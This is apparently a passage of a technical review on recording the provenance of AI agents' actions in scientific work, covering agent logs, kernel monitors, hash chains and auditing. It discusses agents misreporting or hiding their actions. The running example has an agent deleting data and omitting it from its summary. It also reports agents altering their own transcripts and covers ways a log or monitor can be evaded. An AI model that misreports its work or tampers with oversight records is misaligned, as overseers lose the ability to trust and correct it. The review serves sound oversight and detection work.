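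### Capturing prompts and tool calls from inside the program

These profiles focus on tool runs. To explain why an agent ran a tool, a record also needs the prompt and the model's response. *PROV-AGENT* extends PROV with classes for both. It treats each model call as an activity that uses a prompt and a specific model, with settings such as temperature, and generates a response. It attributes the response to the AI agent. Each tool run is another activity, linked to the model calls that informed it and the data it used and produced. Ordinary workflow steps appear in the same graph, so a query can trace the 995-row table back to the tool that made it, and then to the prompt that contained the error message.

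This is part of Flowcept, an open-source program that collects provenance from running software. A developer adds a line of code, called a decorator, above each function that the agent can call as a tool. When the function runs, Flowcept saves its arguments and return value, along with details such as processor use. A wrapper around the language model saves each prompt and response. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools.

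As in Nextflow, a deletion is easier to find if the agent calls a dedicated function than if it runs a script from a shell. The script changes readings.csv as a side effect of the shell tool, outside the tool's arguments and return value, so the decorator can miss the change. A tool without a decorator leaves no such record.

The researchers, from Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories, demonstrated the system on a planned workflow for a metal 3D printer. As the printer lays down each layer, sensors send data to a physics model, which predicts the outcome of several options for the next layer. An agent using GPT-4o then picks one. Each decision feeds into the next, so one mistake could spread through thousands of layers. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was not ready, so the researchers used a workflow that imitated the planned one.

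The researchers showed five queries of the graph. A user could trace a decision back to the first sensor data, list the options and the model's reasoning, retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising decision, follow a decision's effects on later layers, and find where faulty data came from. The researchers did not measure how often the graph helps people find errors. The queries about errors start from a decision that someone already considers wrong, so a scientist who finds a mean of 20.0 plausible has no reason to run them.

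### Rebuilding the graph from logs

Many agents run without any such instrumentation and leave only a log. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, present a prototype that builds a provenance graph from the log afterwards. It treats each tool call as an activity and each output as an entity, then looks for later calls that refer to earlier outputs. In slightly simplified notation, it adds a link from entity eⱼ, the output of call j, to activity aᵢ, which is call i, if

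K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(aᵢ) ≠ ∅ and j < i.

K(eⱼ) is the set of names that identify the output, such as a path or web address, and refs(aᵢ) is the set of names in the later call's arguments. If call 3 returns the file clean.csv and call 9 takes clean.csv as an argument, AgentTrails links them. Weaker evidence, such as a value or column name that appears in both places, produces only a candidate link. A language model then suggests corrections, and the program accepts those that refer to existing items and are consistent with the order of events. AgentTrails keeps exact links, candidates and the model's corrections distinguishable, so a user can ignore the less certain ones.

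This approach works on existing logs, but it cannot recover information missing from them. The command "python clean.py" does not include the name of either version of the table, so an exact match would not connect the deletion to the data. Shared values can also lead to false links, because a number such as 20.0 may appear in several unrelated places.

AgentTrails can combine several runs of the same task and show which steps they share. If only one of five agents working on the same table deleted rows, the deletion would appear as a separate branch, but if all five did, it would look like a normal part of the task. Wu and colleagues demonstrated the comparison on logs from an agent that studies sets of genes, where the lower-scoring runs contained extra steps away from the main path. To test the links, they marked 234 correct ones by hand in 10 logs but have not yet reported how many AgentTrails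 recovers.

### Passing a whole session to someone else

*AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes research software that saves an agent's session as a .science package, a compressed archive of the conversation, the versions of each file, records of computations and reviews, and a list of contents with checksums. The package includes RO-Crate metadata for other programs, but the software relies on its own, more detailed records when it imports a session.

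The developers tested the package with five points on the line y = 2x + 1, for which the mean of y is 7. The first summary contained a deliberate error, a mean of 8. The program's reviewer caught the error, the agent corrected it, and the developers then made a third version without asking for a review. After export and import, the failed review was still attached to the first version and the successful one to the second, and the third had no review. Attaching reviews to versions of the table of readings in the same way would prevent a scientist's approval of the 1,000-row version from carrying over to the 995-row version.

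The developers exported the session twice, once in full and once without an unused note. In each export, all 138 selected comparisons matched the source, and all 146 matched after import. The partial export still listed the note and marked its contents as withheld, so a recipient could distinguish a deliberate omission from a lost file. These comparisons, from one session and one installation, show that the transfer preserved the selected records but not that the program had recorded everything. The program's table of links between file versions and their inputs was empty, although the saved code and data showed which file the agent had used.

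In another test, a carefully documented ordinary folder did as well as the package. The developers asked seven questions about the session, such as which steps the agent had completed and which version a review covered, and found evidence for all seven answers in both. The folder contained the full conversation, the code and the original reviews. The same operator checked both, so the test does not show which one a new reader would understand faster, but it suggests that what a laboratory saves matters more than the format.

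### A valid record can still be false

PROV and RO-Crate give claims about data's history a standard form, but they can't guarantee that the claims are true. Suppose the agent writes its own record and renames the activity from "delete_rows" to "remove_duplicates". The graph is still valid, the hashes still match the files, and the report still traces back to the original table. If the agent's summary also mentions removing duplicates, none of the four queries finds a problem. The scientist could discover the false description by comparing the two tables and seeing that the five missing rows had different reading numbers.

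It therefore helps to know how each statement entered the record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on agent records, separates how a record originates from how it is protected against later modification. Hashes that a program computed from the table before and after the deletion are better evidence than the agent's own statement or a language model's guess from a log. Similarly, the .science records treat an input file that a user attached to a message as weaker evidence of use than one that the program recorded an agent opening.

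Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inspectable AI for Science* that journals mostly rely on authors to describe their own use of AI, with no way to verify what they say. They propose packaging the model's settings, prompts, outputs and human edits as an RO-Crate, and demonstrate this for a literature review. They replaced the transcripts with hashes to keep the text confidential. If they release a transcript later, anyone can check it against its hash, but a hash cannot show whether they left out another conversation.

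### Adoption and the lack of a shared scheme for agents

Software support for these standards is fairly broad for declared workflows. PROV has been a W3C recommendation since 2013, and researchers have extended it for scientific workflows and machine learning. COMPSs' *Resulting crate* shows that this system for running programs on many computers at once can write both Workflow Run Crates and the more detailed Provenance Run Crates. Nextflow can write Provenance Run Crates through a plug-in. Software support does not show how many laboratories use it, however, and a laboratory that never switches on the export has no crate to inspect.

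Agent runs have no comparable common format. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and list a unified scheme for agent records among the open problems. They also found no benchmark that tests the whole chain of provenance. They searched by following citations from 15 works, and no second person coded the results independently, so they may have missed some systems. But the systems described here also record runs in different ways. *PROV-AGENT* has special classes for prompts and model calls, AgentTrails builds its graph from tool calls, and .science stores messages, file versions and reviews in its own database.

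A query written for one of these systems will not run on another without changes. A laboratory that uses several could translate their records into PROV's basic classes, since all the systems describe data and the steps that produced it. The laboratory would have to write the translation itself and decide how to represent prompts, model replies and links that a program inferred. If the translation turned an inferred link into a plain wasDerivedFrom statement, a later reader could not distinguish it from an observed one.

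## Recording an agent's file changes from outside the agent

An agent's record of its own actions can be wrong, but a separate program can record file changes without relying on that record. Scripts are the main difficulty for such a program, because agents often change data by writing and running them.

### Why a log of commands does not show which files changed

If an agent changes a data file with an editing tool, the tool call contains the file's path and the new text, so a log of tool calls records the change. If the agent instead runs "python clean.py", the log contains only the script's name. The script may get the names of the files it opens from a settings file or other code as it runs. A reader could check clean.py to see which files it opens, but only if the agent has not edited or deleted it since.

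The undo function in Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, has the same problem. The function saves the state of files before each user prompt, but Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, warns in its developer documentation that the function tracks only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools, not those made by shell commands such as "sed -i", which edits a file in place. An agent could delete the five readings of −40 with one such command, and the undo function could not restore them unless an editing tool had also changed the table. If no editing tool has changed any file since the chosen point, the menu does not offer to restore files, and a scientist could easily conclude that the files are unchanged.

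### Comparing the folder before and after each command

One remedy is to check the script's results rather than its code. A recorder lists every file in the working folder with its size, time stamp and hash before and after each command, then compares the two lists. For clean.py, the comparison would show that readings.csv shrank from 6,000 to 5,970 bytes and has a new hash. The method works for scripts in any language and needs no special permissions.

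Comparing a folder before and after a command shows only the command's net effect. Reading a file does not change it, so the comparison cannot show which tables a script used. It also misses temporary files that the script creates and then deletes, and changes to files outside the folder, such as raw data on a shared drive. If a colleague saves a file in the folder while the script is running, the comparison will list that file among the script's changes.

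Hashing every file before and after each command would be slow in a large folder. A recorder can save time by hashing only files whose size or timestamp has changed, but, like Nextflow's default mode, it then misses any edit that preserves both.

### Tracing the files that a program opens

The other remedy is to monitor the program while it runs. To open, read or write a file, a program normally has to make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Software that can observe these calls can list the files involved. On Linux and similar systems, a debugging function called ptrace lets one program pause another at each system call and inspect the call.

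ReproZip, which packages experiments so that others can rerun them, uses ptrace. *File-based localization of numerical perturbations in data analysis pipelines* (2020) describes using ReproZip to list the processes a pipeline started and the files each one read and wrote, including temporary files, without changing the pipeline. According to ReproZip's early documentation, the record also includes each program's arguments and environment settings, and any files it renamed. For clean.py, the record would list readings.csv as both read and written.

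*Low-level I/O Monitoring for Scientific Workflows* (2024) notes that stopping a program at every system call can slow it down considerably, and describes a filter that stops it only for the calls that matter. The usual slowdown is hard to estimate because, as Grayson, Aguilar and colleagues (2024) found in *A benchmark suite and performance analysis of user-space provenance collectors*, earlier studies measured it on benchmarks that could not be compared with one another. A script that opens thousands of small files will probably slow down much more than one that spends an hour on arithmetic.

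noWorkflow, a tool for Python scripts, records more detail about less software. In 2017, Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, in *noWorkflow*, described how a user types "now run" instead of "python" and leaves the script as it is. The tool copies each file before and after the script reads or writes it, so it would keep both the 1,000-row table and the 995-row one. It also saves the version of Python, the libraries with their versions, and the function calls with their arguments and results. It does not directly record network or database access. If the readings were in a database, noWorkflow would save the call to the function that deleted them but not the five rows. It also stores everything in a folder next to the script, where an agent could change it.

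### How K-Dense BYOK records a session

K-Dense BYOK ("bring your own keys") is an open-source research assistant that runs on the scientist's own computer and records its agent's file changes mainly by comparing folders. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes version 0.9.14. All four authors work for K-Dense Inc., which develops the system and sells a hosted research platform. They list many of the recorder's gaps, and anyone can check the design against the public code. But they did not measure how often the recorder misses a change, and when they compared the system with two other platforms on twenty research prompts, they scored the files that the agents delivered, not the log.

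The application runs the agent's tool calls and appends one line per call to a log, a text file in the project folder, without ever changing earlier lines. Each line records the tool and its inputs, the time, the run, the model, and the files that the call read and wrote, with a SHA-256 hash of each file. The agent can write files, run commands and add notes to a separate notebook, but it has no tool that writes to this log.

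For the running example, the log might look like this, with an invented layout and shortened hashes:

```
14  10:41:07  read     readings.csv
      read   readings.csv  3f9a  observed
15  10:41:32  command  python make_report.py
      no changed files
16  10:42:10  write    clean.py  "... keep rows where value >= 0 ..."
      wrote  clean.py      c2d7  observed
17  10:42:15  command  python clean.py
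      wrote  readings.csv  b71c  observed
18  10:42:21  command  python make_report.py
      wrote  report.html   e05b  observed
```

Line 17 shows that the table changed while clean.py was running, and line 16 contains the instruction that removed the negative readings. A scientist who reads both lines learns what the agent's summary left out. The reason may be in line 15, where the report command left no new report and so probably failed. The log stores hashes, not copies, so the scientist needs a saved table with the hash 3f9a to see or restore the five values.

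These lines would be the same whether a loose cable had produced the readings of −40 or the sample had been that cold. The log therefore shows the deletion but not whether it was justified. The notebook may help, because the agent uses it to record hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. The agent might have written that −40 is the value the sensor returns when it loses contact, which the scientist could check against the sensor's manual. If the agent recorded only a repair to the report script, line 17 shows that the entry is incomplete.

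### Labels for uncertain links and outdated files

The word "observed" in the log is one of three labels for the link between a step and a file.

| Label | When the recorder uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | A tool names the file it works on, or the folder comparison finds a change that no neighbouring step could explain | clean.py runs alone and readings.csv changes |
| Inferred | The comparison finds a change, but a neighbouring step could account for it | clean.py and a charting script run at the same time, and readings.csv changes |
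| Declared | Only the model has asserted the link | The agent states that the mean came from readings.csv |

The recorder never reclassifies a declared link as observed, so the links the model declared stay separate from those the recorder detected. An observed link can still be wrong if someone edits the table outside the application while a command is running.

Each file is also labeled "current" if it still matches the record, "stale" if its contents have changed since, or "unverified" if the recorder cannot determine whether they have. The application also flags a notebook entry that cites an earlier version of a file. If the agent notes at 10:30 that the mean of readings.csv is 19.7, the application would flag that note after the deletion, and a scientist who followed it up would find line 17. If the agent writes its first note after the deletion, the application has nothing to flag,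 because the 995-row table is already the current version. A "current" label therefore does not show that the data are complete.

### Published limits and how the recorder flags them

| Limit | Value | What the recorder does beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Files in one folder comparison | 20,000 | Marks the step as too large to compare fully |
| Size of a file it will hash | 512 MB | Keeps the size and time stamp, and marks the file as not fingerprinted |
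| Links to files per step | 200 | Drops the rest and reports how many |
| Stored inputs per tool call | 4 KB | Keeps a shortened preview |

The recorder also marks a step if the comparison fails or has no earlier state to compare with. Without these marks, a log that left things out would look the same as a log of a session in which nothing else happened. If a script rewrites 1,000 files, the scientist sees 200 links and a note that 800 are missing.

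The limits are generous for a 6,000-byte table but not for the files in some fields. Microscopes and DNA sequencers often produce files larger than 512 MB, so the recorder may have no hash for the raw data, which a laboratory most needs to keep. Because of the 4 KB limit, if clean.py were 300 lines long, the preview in line 16 might not include the line that drops negative readings. The scientist would then need the script itself, and could check it against the recorded hash to confirm that it is the version the agent wrote.

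### Gaps in the record

The folder comparison runs in the background, so two commands can finish before the first comparison starts. The recorder then cannot match each change to a command, so it labels the links as inferred, which makes the gap visible in the record. This may happen often in busy projects, because up to ten chats can work in the same folder at once. The scientist would know that the table had changed but would have to read both scripts to find out which one deleted the rows.

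The recorder can miss changes in two other ways that leave no sign at the time. If a command finishes before the application completes its first survey of the folder, the application may treat the command's changes as part of the starting state. Deleting five rows takes a few milliseconds, so a deletion at the start of a session in a large folder could go entirely unrecorded. The recorder also looks for changes in a file's size or time stamp, so it misses a rewrite that preserves both. The labels for files offer some protection against such rewrites because the application does not accept a matching size and time stamp as proof that a file is unchanged. A later hash check would probably reveal the rewrite, but not which step caused it.

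Work that the agent hands to other agents, which K-Dense calls "specialists", is harder to follow. The application reconstructs this work afterwards from the specialists' own records and only then hashes their files, which may be some time after they were written. If the hash matches later, the file has not changed since the application collected it, but it could have changed before then. The reconstruction goes only one level deep, so if a data-cleaning specialist passes the table to a second specialist, the main agent's record does not include the second one's session. Jobs on rented cloud machines do not appear in the log.

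Brueckner and colleagues consider the missing software environment the most important gap. The log omits random seeds and the versions of Python and its libraries. If a library update changed how the report script handled blank cells, the same script and table could give a different mean, and the log would not contain the reason. Pimentel and colleagues' tool already saved library versions in 2017, so observing a program from outside does not make this gap unavoidable.

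### Having no tool for the log is not the same as having no access

The agent has no tool for writing to the log, but it has a shell. Its commands run with the scientist's permissions, and the log is an ordinary text file in the project folder. Nothing in the published design would stop a command from editing or deleting that file. An agent could do this by accident, for example by deleting a folder of old logs when the scientist asks it to free up disk space. Brueckner and colleagues describe the notebook as hash-chained in their title, and linking entries by hash can expose a later edit but not prevent it.

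Giving the agent no tool for editing the log still offers some protection, because an agent that follows its usual routines will not rewrite the log in passing, as it might if it had a tool called "update_log". A file permission protects the log much better because it applies whatever the agent tries. To get that protection, a laboratory could run the agent under a separate user account that cannot write to the log, or in a container that has no access to it. Brueckner and colleagues recommend such isolation for a different reason, to keep an agent from reading saved passwords when it handles untrusted documents.

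### Capture inside and outside the agent's program

A recorder can run inside the agent's program, as PROV-AGENT's does, or in the operating system. K-Dense's recorder is between the two. It is independent of the model but belongs to the harness, so a fault in the harness could affect both the agent's work and the record of it.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *AgentSight* that a recorder inside the program captures the agent's reasoning and choice of tool, but loses track of events once the agent runs a shell command. They note that a recorder in the operating system captures the file access but not the reason for it, so a useful script and a harmful one can look alike.

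Their system, AgentSight, combines the two views from outside the agent. It uses eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the Linux kernel. One program reads the messages between agent and model at the point where the computer encrypts or decrypts them, and another records new processes and file access. AgentSight then links a message to an action using three signs: the action came from the agent's process or one of its children, it followed the message within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or its arguments appear in the message. For example, if the model's reply contains "python clean.py" and a Python process opens readings.csv a moment later, AgentSight can connect them. A second language model then examines the combined record for suspicious behaviour. In one test, it recognised that an agent had followed a hidden instruction to send out a password file. That test was a single staged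 attack, though, and deleting five faulty readings to repair a report looks much more like ordinary work.

The time window does not help if the change happens hours later. Suppose the agent only writes clean.py, and a scheduled job runs it overnight. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, address this by marking everything the agent has influenced. Their monitor, also built on eBPF, applies four rules:

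1. A process that a marked process starts is also marked.
2. A file becomes marked when a marked process writes to it.
3. A process becomes marked when it reads a marked file.
4. When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

The mark passes from the agent's process to clean.py, then to the overnight job when it reads the script, and then from the job to readings.csv. In a controlled test, the monitor reconstructed a similar chain that was missing from the agent program's own log.

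A mark shows only that an influence was possible. If the overnight job reads one harmless settings file from the agent, every file it writes afterwards is marked, and after a few weeks much of the project might be marked too. The monitor also has no rule for deleting a whole file. It tracks ordinary read and write calls, so it would probably miss programs that change a file by mapping it into memory, as some scientific libraries do with large arrays. Because it does not compare contents, it would show that clean.py wrote to the table, but finding the five missing rows would still require a saved copy.

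| | Inside the agent's program | Outside it, in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Developers add code to tools and model calls and keep it up to date | An administrator installs a monitor, which slowed tasks by 0.2% to 4.9% in the two studies |
| Detail | Prompts, replies and tool inputs | Files that scripts and their child processes read or wrote, but not the reasons |
| Trust | The program has to record its own actions | The kernel has to be sound, and the agent must not control it |

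The systems' own developers measured the slowdowns. Zheng and colleagues found an average of 2.9% across three programming tasks, each run three times, and Cui and colleagues found 0.2% to 3.5% on two types of processor. These slowdowns are small enough that speed is a poor reason to avoid kernel monitoring. Permissions are a bigger obstacle, since many scientists cannot install a kernel monitor on a shared university cluster. Folder comparison doesn't need those permissions, and K-Dense BYOK runs on macOS and Windows as well as Linux.

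The kernel's better trust rating also depends on how the laboratory sets up the computer. Cui and colleagues assume that the agent has not gained control of the kernel. An agent in an ordinary user account normally cannot do this, but one that can run commands as administrator could switch the monitor off. Some scientists give the agent administrator rights so that it can install software without asking for a password each time.

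## Why a tamper-evident log can still be incomplete

A monitor outside the agent still saves its record in a file, and someone with enough access can edit that file later. Tamper-evident logs make such edits detectable. This protects log integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries since the recorder wrote them, but it doesn't ensure log completeness, meaning that every relevant action has an entry. An unaltered log can still omit the deletion of the five readings if the recorder never captured it.

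### How a hash chain exposes an edit

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. The starting value h_0 is a fixed string, often all zeros. The table applies the formula to three entries from the running example, with invented and shortened hashes.

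| i | Entry e_i | Calculation | h_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41 read readings.csv, 1,000 rows | H(0000 ‖ e₁) | 5c1e |
| 2 | 10:42 ran clean.py, readings.csv now has 995 rows | H(5c1e ‖ e₂) | a07d |
| 3 | 10:43 ran make_report.py, mean 20.0 | H(a07d ‖ e₃) | 92f4 |

Suppose someone later changes the second entry to "ran clean.py, no changed files". The new text hashes to 3b88, which does not match the stored a07d, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds the edit. If the editor also replaces a07d with 3b88, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because the recorder computed 92f4 from a07d. To hide the edit, the editor has to recompute every later hash in the log.

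Anyone who can write to the log can easily rebuild the chain after an edit, because the formula is public and needs no secret. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports that recording and chaining one entry takes about 48 microseconds. At that speed, rebuilding a chain of a million entries would take under a minute. In the example, the rebuilt chain would end in, say, d61a instead of 92f4, but it would be internally consistent. Only someone who had noted 92f4 beforehand, in a place the editor could not reach, could tell that the chain was not the original. Such a note is called a checkpoint.

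Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later hash depends on that entry. In the example, someone could therefore drop the third entry and leave a valid chain of two. The chain also missed every fork, in which the writer keeps two valid versions of the history. The researchers detected all the forks by comparing the log with checkpoints on a public blockchain.

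### Signatures, time stamps and public logs

A checkpoint can take several forms, which differ in whom the scientist must trust. With a digital signature, the harness signs the last hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it. This stops an outsider from passing off a rebuilt chain as the harness's own, but the harness itself can still rebuild the chain and sign it again.

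A time stamp involves a second party. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), also known as RFC 3161, defines the usual format for requesting one. The laboratory sends only a hash to a time-stamping authority, so the authority never sees the log. The authority adds the time, signs the hash and time together, and returns them. If the laboratory had the hash 92f4 stamped at 10:45, a chain rebuilt the next day could not carry a 10:45 stamp.

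The harness could still prepare two chains during the session, one with the deletion and one without, have both stamped at 10:45, and later show either one. A public append-only log makes this harder. It publishes the root of a Merkle tree over all its entries, and independent witnesses co-sign each new root, so the operator cannot easily show different histories to different people. Anyone who searched the log for the session would find both chains.

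| What happens to the last hash | What this adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The harness stores it beside the log | Exposes careless edits | Anyone with write access can rebuild the chain |
| The harness signs it | Identifies the signer | The harness can sign a rebuilt chain |
| An authority time-stamps it | Shows that the chain existed by a certain time | The harness can have two chains stamped |
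| A public log publishes it | Makes a second chain visible | Nobody may look for one |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that investigators found agents trying to alter their own transcripts. Keeping checkpoints elsewhere is therefore a practical precaution, including for the hash-chained notebook in K-Dense BYOK.

Checkpoints protect only the entries made before them. If the laboratory makes one every hour on the hour, anyone who controls the log can rewrite the 10:42 entry until 11:00. Most kinds of checkpoint cost little to make more often. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that a blockchain checkpoint after every 100 actions would cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheap network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and recommend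 a public blockchain only where parties to a dispute have not agreed on someone neutral, a situation few laboratories face with their own agents.

### A valid chain with a missing entry

Suppose the harness never writes the second entry. It computes h₁ from the first entry as before, then computes the next hash from h₁ and the entry about the report. The result is a valid chain of two entries. The signature is genuine, and so is the time stamp, because the harness sent the authority the last hash of the incomplete log. Brömme (2026) makes a related point in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that if a compromised harness replaces a real entry with a harmless one before hashing, the time stamp certifies the substitute.

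If an action bypasses the recorder, no later check of the log will reveal it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore list completeness as a non-goal for their recorder.

Numbering log entries can expose some omissions. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recorders at five points an agent must pass to act, including model calls and tool calls. Each recorder numbers its own events in sequence, so if the deletion was event 2 and somebody later removes its entry, the series jumps from 1 to 3. The method works only if the recorder is independent of the agent and the event reaches it. A harness that leaves out the deletion can give the number 2 to the report instead.

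The proposal also requires whoever deploys the agent to publish, before work begins, a signed list of the routes that the recorders cover and the known routes that they don't. An investigator can then tell evidence that has gone missing from evidence that nobody planned to collect. For the table of readings, the list might show the shared drive as covered and the scientist's laptop as not covered.

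### When two histories leave the same records

These examples share a logical structure, which *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sets out as a proof. The proof concerns claims that every action of some kind met a stated policy, such as "the scientist approved every change the agent made to readings.csv". An auditor applies a rule to the available records, and the rule returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

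Two assumptions describe who writes the records:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. It may leave out an action but never records one that did not happen.
- An independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records.

Suppose the harness's log has three entries: the agent read the table, edited the report script and wrote the report. In one possible history, the agent did only that and never changed the table, so the claim is true. In another, it also deleted five rows without asking and the harness didn't log the deletion, so the claim is false. The log is the same in both histories, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule can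 only return "undecidable".

The same reasoning applies to any log that the audited party writes alone, because that party could always have left out one more unapproved deletion. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints held by an outsider do not change this, since the same three entries produce the same hashes in both histories. A record from someone else can distinguish the two. If the scientist saved the table before the session, comparing it with the present one will show 1,000 rows in the first history and 995 in the second.

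Refuting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Because the claim covers every change, one authenticated exception is enough to refute it. Suppose the file server's log shows that the agent's account wrote to readings.csv at 10:42, and the register of approvals for that period is complete and contains none for this change. The claim is then false, whatever other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have revealed any exception.

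It matters whether the register is complete. In Zhao's invented case about a firm's emails, the firm lost a server log during a storage migration. No approval survives for one email, but the lost log might have contained one, so the verdict on that email is "undecidable". Another email appears in the mail gateway's log but not in the agent's signed log, and it also stays undecided because a person might have sent it from the shared account. Laboratories that run an agent under the scientist's account will have the same problem.

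The first assumption is generous, since a harness could also record things that never happened. The impossibility result still holds without this assumption, because dropping it only adds histories that the auditor must rule out. However, refutations that depend on the audited party's own entries become weaker. The second assumption is harder to meet in practice, since a real file server may lose entries or have a wrong clock.

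The proof is only about certainty, so a scientist who accepts some risk of error can still reasonably trust a harness that has been reliable over many checked sessions. But that trust depends on the earlier checks, which required a second record.

### What deployed harnesses keep

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the harness wrote the log and the checksum itself. The other 13 kept no such log.

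A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from a second company also found no framework that qualified, and it agreed with the first on 15 of the 16 verdicts. The human reviewers checked other properties but not this one. The audit covers only published code, so it leaves out products such as Claude Code.

The researchers then added a hash chain to the record kept by one harness, aider, and made aider falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a made-up statement from the model that every test had passed. The chain was valid in all 28 runs. The formula guarantees this result because the chain covers whatever the harness writes.

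SWE-agent, an unmodified harness, also produced incomplete records. It accepts one tool call per turn. If a model sends several at once, or uses an argument that the harness doesn't accept, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In runs with GPT-5.5, 19 of 28 records were missing tool calls that the model had sent. Across all the runs, 37 of 412 calls were missing. The records looked complete, and Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because they kept a second record outside the harness.

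These calls probably changed no files, since the harness rejected nearly all of them. Their absence from the record matters more for judging the agent. If a model tried to delete the five readings and SWE-agent rejected the call for its format, the record would not show the attempt. The problem was mostly confined to SWE-agent. Among 365 unaltered records from several harnesses and models, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them written by SWE-agent.

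### How well readers spot an altered record

A careful reader might notice that something is missing even without a second record. To test this, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records of agents repairing software and made one change to each copy, either removing an entry, rewriting one or adding one for an event that never happened. They refined the changes until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick the altered one. Three language models and a panel of people then judged the copies one at a time.

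| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five unaltered records. The people were volunteers the researchers knew, so professional auditors might do better. The alterations were also careful, and readers would probably catch more of them if they were clumsy.

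Omissions were especially hard to detect. Two of the models were asked whether records from the aider experiment were faithful. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. Both did much better with the invented sentence about passing tests, which Claude flagged in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11. An invented claim can look suspicious when the record contains no test output to support it, whereas a missing entry leaves no claim to check.

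The same models correctly identified the software fault that the agent had worked on from the records in 74% to 91% of runs. But when they had to quote the passages behind their answers and mark which ones rested on more than the agent's own words, the share they marked was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. A laboratory that asks a model to review an agent's log may therefore get a correct account of the work but be wrongly assured that the log supports it.

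### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues' remedy is to have a second party, outside the harness, keep its own record of the same run. They used a proxy between the harness and the model to log every request and reply, and a monitor to log every process that started and every file that changed. Both wrote to a hash-chained ledger with RFC 3161 timestamps.

A program then compared the harness's record with the ledger. Anything in the ledger but not in the record was an omission, and anything in the record but not in the ledger was an invention or a rewrite. The program looked for matching text, so nobody had to judge whether an entry was plausible.

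In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before making 84 new runs with three harnesses. The program found 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, though it did find the calls that SWE-agent itself had dropped. To check that the rules were not too lax, the researchers compared each of 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, and the program flagged every one.

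In an earlier test on 115 held-out records from five harnesses, the program found 109 alterations. Its false-alarm rate is less certain because it depends on the rules' exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes but that never reaches the model. With the exemptions fixed in advance, the program flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. After the researchers read the records and added more exemptions, it flagged one.

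These rates cannot be compared directly with the readers' rates because the readers judged a different set of records. On the readers' 115 pairs, the program found 98 alterations, but it could compare each altered copy with its original. The difference is still large enough to favor using a second record over improving the reader. Giving the models the ledger did not make them noticeably better at naming the fault.

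Dai and colleagues also tested whether a language model that knew the rules could get fabrications past the comparison. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded, because the program checked only whether that text appeared somewhere in the record. A one-line fix stopped all 50 attempts in the second round but caused a few false alarms.

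In a harder case, the harness sent the model the same false result that it put in the record, reporting a failed test as passed. The proxy logged the false result as sent. The monitor caught it in all 11 runs where it occurred because it had logged the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed. Exit codes would not always help with data. If a harness reported 1,000 rows when the table had 995, the script's exit code would be the same either way, and someone would need the file itself to detect the false count.

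The experiments used five harnesses and software tasks of at most seven minutes, so they did not test long data analyses. They also measured whether the harness's record was faithful, which is different from whether the agent's summary was.

### Receipts from the service that receives an action

A laboratory need not build its own monitor if the services that an agent uses keep signed records. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, describes a protocol called Sello for this purpose. If the table of readings were on a storage server that supported it, the deletion would produce a receipt as follows:

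1. The agent asks the server to replace readings.csv and presents an access token, which contains the scientist's public encryption key.
2. The server carries out the request and writes a receipt with the time, the result, and hashes of what it received and returned.
3. The server encrypts the receipt so that only the scientist can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public append-only log.
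4. The scientist later looks up the receipts for that token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

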